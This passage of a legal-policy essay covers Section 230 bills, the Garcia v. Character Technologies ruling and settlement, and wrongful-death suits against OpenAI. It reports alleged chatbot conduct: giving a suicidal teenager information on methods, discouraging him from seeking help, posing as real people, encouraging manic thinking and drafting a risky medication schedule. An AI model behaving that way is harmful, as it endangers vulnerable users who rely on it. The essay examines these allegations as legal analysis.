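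A coalition letter of December 11, which the R Street Institute (2023) published, handled this point better. It noted that a platform often cannot tell whether a user made an image with the platform's own tool, saved it and posted it later. The signatories included the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF. Masnick's Copia Institute also signed, as did Chamber of Progress, where Miers worked when she wrote her Techdirt article, so the letter was not independent support for Techdirt's position.

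The letter's best new argument concerned moderation. Many services use AI to find and label abusive posts. If a user sued over a removal, the service's conduct would involve generative AI, so under the bill the service would lose (c)(1) protection. It could still use (c)(2)(A), but it would have to show good faith, which a judge can seldom decide without evidence. The bill was meant to make AI companies more careful, but it could have discouraged websites from using AI to remove abuse.

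The signatories also argued that a user who tricked ChatGPT into producing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI was held liable. This argument is less convincing, because the user helped create the libel and so Section 230 does not protect them.

Masnick and the coalition both objected to allowing claims under state law. The letter cited a Texas proposal to make online services liable for letting residents see material that helps them obtain abortion drugs. Section 230 would block such a law, but the Senate bill might have let Texas enforce it against services that use AI. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* called the exception a weapon for state legislatures. The danger was real, though the First Amendment would still have limited what Texas could do. But defamation and most personal injury claims also arise under state law,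 so a bill limited to federal claims would not have helped most victims. Listing the permitted state claims would have answered much of the objection.

On December 13, Senator Josh Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill. He said it gave AI companies "no special protections from government" and let parents go to court on the same terms as anyone else, according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. In *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, Techdirt was surprised to agree with Cruz, whom it blames for the myth that Section 230 makes websites choose between being a "platform" and a "publisher". It dismissed most of his reasoning but acknowledged that he had made "a few good points". The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

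### Later bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have reintroduced the bill, but both joined an attempt to abolish Section 230 for everyone. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) that December with eight cosponsors. It would repeal the law two years after enactment. Durbin's office says in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) that the purpose is to let people harmed online sue the companies responsible.

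Techdirt had attacked the plan earlier in 2025, in *Democratic Senators Team Up With MAGA To Hand Trump A Censorship Machine*. Miers also wrote against it there. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, she argued that Democrats were wrong to assume that repeal would make companies moderate more.

*Senators Want To Hold The Open Internet Hostage*, Masnick's Techdirt reply to the December bill, focuses on Durbin's remark that repeal would "force Big Tech to come to the table". Masnick objects that this invites Meta to write the replacement. He also says that repeal "doesn't hurt Meta at all", because Meta, unlike small forums, can afford to win its cases. His example is Veoh, a YouTube competitor that won a copyright suit but went out of business because of the legal fees.

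Repeal would probably hurt small sites most, but it would hurt Meta too. Masnick says Meta can do without Section 230, yet in 2026 the company went to the Ninth Circuit to try to use the law to stop thousands of lawsuits. Wyden agrees with Masnick about repeal, though they disagree about chatbots. Repeal may matter less to chatbot companies than to forums, because if Section 230 doesn't cover chatbot output, those companies have little protection to lose. By June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to committee.

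Durbin and Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which Techdirt does not appear to have discussed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue. This avoids the 2023 bill's worst drafting fault, because a claim would depend on harm from the AI system itself, and a website would not lose its protection for users' posts just because it offered a grammar checker.

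## Lawsuits over deaths, and whether chatbot output is protected speech

Several families have sued AI companies under existing state law after a relative died, without waiting for Congress to classify AI systems as products. In the first of these suits to reach a ruling, the company relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. Masnick argued against this kind of liability in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI.

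### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023, mostly to talk with characters from *Game of Thrones*. By his mother's account, he became addicted within months, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot he had fallen in love with.

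His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes her 126-page complaint against Character Technologies, the company behind the app. Garcia also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had earlier developed a chatbot that Google declined to release. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

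Garcia argued that Section 230 did not apply, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Character.AI does not seem to have disputed this. Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide* reported that the company's motion to dismiss did not explicitly cite the law, and the judge did not mention it in the order. To use Section 230, the company would have had to name someone else who provided the chatbot's words, and the obvious candidate was the 14-year-old boy who used it.

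The company also tried to end the case early on First Amendment grounds. It argued that damages would violate the right of millions of users to "engage in and receive protected speech", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The company compared the case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide.

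Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, sees a tactical reason for stressing the users' rights. The company could avoid saying whether it was the publisher of the chatbot's words, and so could still deny being one in a defamation suit. But he thinks the company gave up some of its strongest arguments by doing this, and he is uncomfortable with a defense based on a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to the chatbot's output.

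### Judge Conway's order

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), filed on May 21, let most of the case proceed. Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, because courts often let sellers defend their customers' rights. In one case she cited, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer.

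The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway replied that it had not explained how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, so the company needed to show that its chatbots did something similar.

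Conway also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation. Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" and should be removed. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that situation.

Goldman calls this part of the order "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". He writes that words strung together are speech, and that the only real question is who is speaking. Clay Calvert also thinks the ruling is mistaken in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. EFF, which filed a brief in the case with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that without First Amendment protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

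EFF's example is a good reason to expect higher courts to protect at least some chatbot output. Barrett's remarks are weak support for the opposite view, since she was asking a question about moderation and wrote only for herself. Without evidence, Conway declined to decide whether the output is protected. Protection would not end every suit, because people can still recover damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud.

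The product liability claims raised a similar problem. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and Conway cited cases in which they had refused to do so for a video game and for *Dungeons & Dragons*. She also cited a Florida decision that went the other way. A man hit by a Lyft driver said the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver, and the trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design.

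Conway drew the same line, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and chatbots that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That argument is persuasive for the stuttering, which is part of what the chatbot writes, but less so for the age check, which a judge can assess without reading any conversations. Goldman also argued that the Constitution forbids the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

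The line would still have made Garcia's case harder to prove. The app was rated for children 12 and over when Sewell used it, so an age check alone might not have kept him out. She would have had to show that better design would have saved him, and could not simply have blamed his death on what the chatbot wrote.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct has to be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in front of her. Conway kept Google in the case as an alleged component supplier and accomplice. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that licenses its model liable for whatever others build with it.

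In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers announced a historic victory. They said Conway had reached the core issue of whether the underlying model was a defective product, but she had only given them a chance to prove it was.

### A settlement before any appeal

After losing its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that developers express themselves through how they train and adjust a model, and that users express themselves by steering the conversation. The brief called the result "collaborative, but unquestionably expressive". FIRE also warned that early rulings on a new technology can become the accepted rule for decades.

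FIRE's argument is hard to reconcile with Techdirt's position on Section 230, because the law does not protect a developer for output it creates together with the user. A company can raise both defenses, but proving that the chatbot's words are the company's own expression weakens its claim that somebody else provided them.

TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued the opposite before Conway ruled. In its brief, the clinic said that a model's output is not speech because statistical methods produce it without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human made. The copyright comparison is weak because copyright exists to reward authors, whereas the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. The clinic was more convincing when it said that a judge could not settle the question without evidence, and Conway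 took much the same view.

No appeals court ruled on the issue. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

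Masnick expects most weak suits to fail eventually on First Amendment grounds, even without Section 230. That defense did not end *Garcia* early, and because the case settled, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded later. Techdirt does not appear to have published an article about Conway's order. Two episodes of *Ctrl-Alt-Speech*, a Techdirt podcast that Masnick co-hosts, list Character.AI among their subjects, but the episode pages contain no opinion on the case.

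### Who is to blame for a suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began confiding in ChatGPT in November 2024 and died the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in a state court that August. According to the New York Times report that Masnick quotes in Techdirt, ChatGPT first answered with empathy and repeatedly urged Adam to tell someone how he felt, but it also gave him information about suicide methods when he asked, and at key moments it discouraged him from seeking help.

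Masnick calls the conversations horrifying and understands why people want to hold OpenAI accountable, but he opposes holding anyone legally responsible for another person's suicide. He argues that doing so denies the agency of the person who died and lets people considering suicide use the law to take revenge. He recalls a high school friend who died after a breakup. Under a broad liability rule, somebody might have sued the friend's former partner, who was already traumatized.

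A commenter objected that people can have agency and still be open to influence, especially when they are vulnerable. The law accounts for this in children. Garcia, for instance, could void any contract her son had made with Character.AI because he was a minor. Sewell was 14 and Adam was 16, so an argument about respecting an adult's choices applies to them only in part.

The breakup example is also weaker than Masnick suggests, because the law already protects the former partner. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty to that person. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody or control over Sewell and relied instead on its control over the app, but she cited no authority for treating that as enough. Conway found a possible duty only because the company had released a product that created a foreseeable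 risk it could control. Ending a relationship creates no such duty. Revenge is also a more realistic worry for a former partner than for a software company.

Masnick's doubts make more sense as an argument about causation. Miers (2026) points out in the Techdirt article *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that the people in these cases showed warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that Adam had reportedly looked for help elsewhere first. A jury could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT caused his death. But an earlier illness does not excuse a company that made it worse, and some of the warning signs were in the chat messages. Masnick writes that ChatGPT "doesn't know the context", but Adam had been describing his state of mind to it for months, so his parents can argue that a better-designed system would have used that information.

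### Whether lawsuits make chatbots safer

Masnick's main practical objection is that lawsuits push companies to spy on their users. After the Raine suit, OpenAI said it would send conversations to human reviewers when its systems detected a user planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban the user and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. Masnick fears that calling the police could get someone in crisis killed, and he doubts that OpenAI's staff could tell when to do it.

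The policy he quotes did not go quite that far. It covered threats to other people, and OpenAI said in the same passage that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. But later that month OpenAI came close to what Masnick had predicted when it said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal minor, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

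He goes further, saying that companies facing lawsuits find ways to shift risk and monitor users rather than develop better policies. The same reader answered that companies respond to whatever incentives the law creates, so lawmakers should shape those incentives carefully. Whether liability encourages monitoring depends on the kind of claim. A rule that punishes a company for missing a dangerous message encourages it to read every message, while a rule against chatbots insisting they are real people, as Garcia said many Character.AI chatbots did, requires no monitoring. Age checks fall in between, since they usually mean collecting more personal data.

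Legislators can also define the duty themselves, which gives companies less reason to guess what a jury will want. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported in October 2025 that California had passed a law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content.

Miers, who now teaches law at the University of Akron, raised a different objection with her student Ray Yeh in April 2026. Their *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* describes chatbots as a form of first aid for people who are struggling but not in crisis. They argue that holding companies liable for chatbots' responses could worsen users' distress and discourage them from saying how they feel. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* endorsed the argument in May and compared the alarm over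 chatbots to earlier panics about cyberbullying and social media.

The danger they describe is plausible. A lawyer worried about the next lawsuit might well prefer a chatbot that recites a hotline number and ends the conversation. But this is a much stronger reason to protect chatbots that try to help and do it imperfectly than to protect a company whose chatbot gives information about methods to a teenager who has said he is suicidal. A narrow law could protect only the first kind of response.

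### Dangerous books and personal answers

Masnick also doubts that OpenAI broke any law, and he cites two cases about dangerous books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people fell ill after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The publisher was not liable, Masnick explains, because it did not know the information was wrong. In *Smith v. Linn*, the First Amendment protected the publisher of a diet book after a reader followed the diet and died. He argues that if those rulings were wrong, lawyers would look for a book, video or Wikipedia page to blame after every death.

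These cases make it hard to sue an AI company merely because its chatbot repeated information available in a library. They protect the company less if it knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Conway found her complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the risks. The *Winter* court also did not rule out treating some information as a product. It noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might qualify too.

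A book also differs from a chatbot in what its publisher can know about the reader. The mushroom encyclopedia was the same for everyone, and its publisher had no way of learning which mushrooms a reader was about to cook. ChatGPT wrote each answer for Adam after he had described his feelings to it. A human adviser with the same information would have had much more reason to take care than a book's author.

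Another reader of Masnick's article compared ChatGPT to television doctors, who give bad advice to millions of people without breaking the law. A television doctor can't hear the viewer, so the comparison works better for a single factual question from a stranger than for months of conversation with one boy.

The type of chatbot may also matter. On a Lawfare podcast in September 2025, the researcher Renée DiResta described Character.AI's chatbots as explicitly designed for fantasy and role-play. That makes them more like the games and stories that courts have protected. ChatGPT's answer to a practical question looks more like advice, so OpenAI may find it harder than Character Technologies did to argue that it is selling fiction.

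### The suits pending in late 2026

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in the Raine case on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that the Raines make strict product liability claims, which depend on ChatGPT being a product, and that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most claims of this kind.

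Plaintiffs have continued to file suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death, and Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a San Francisco suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

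Some of the newer cases concern medical advice rather than suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The parents say ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

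Masnick's argument about agency has little force in the epilepsy case, because the parents are complaining about bad medical advice, not a decision to die. *Winter* and *Smith* are closer to this case, since both involved people who trusted published information about what was safe to eat. But the parents say ChatGPT drew up the schedule specifically for their daughter. Doctors also give advice in words, and patients can sue them for malpractice when that advice is careless.
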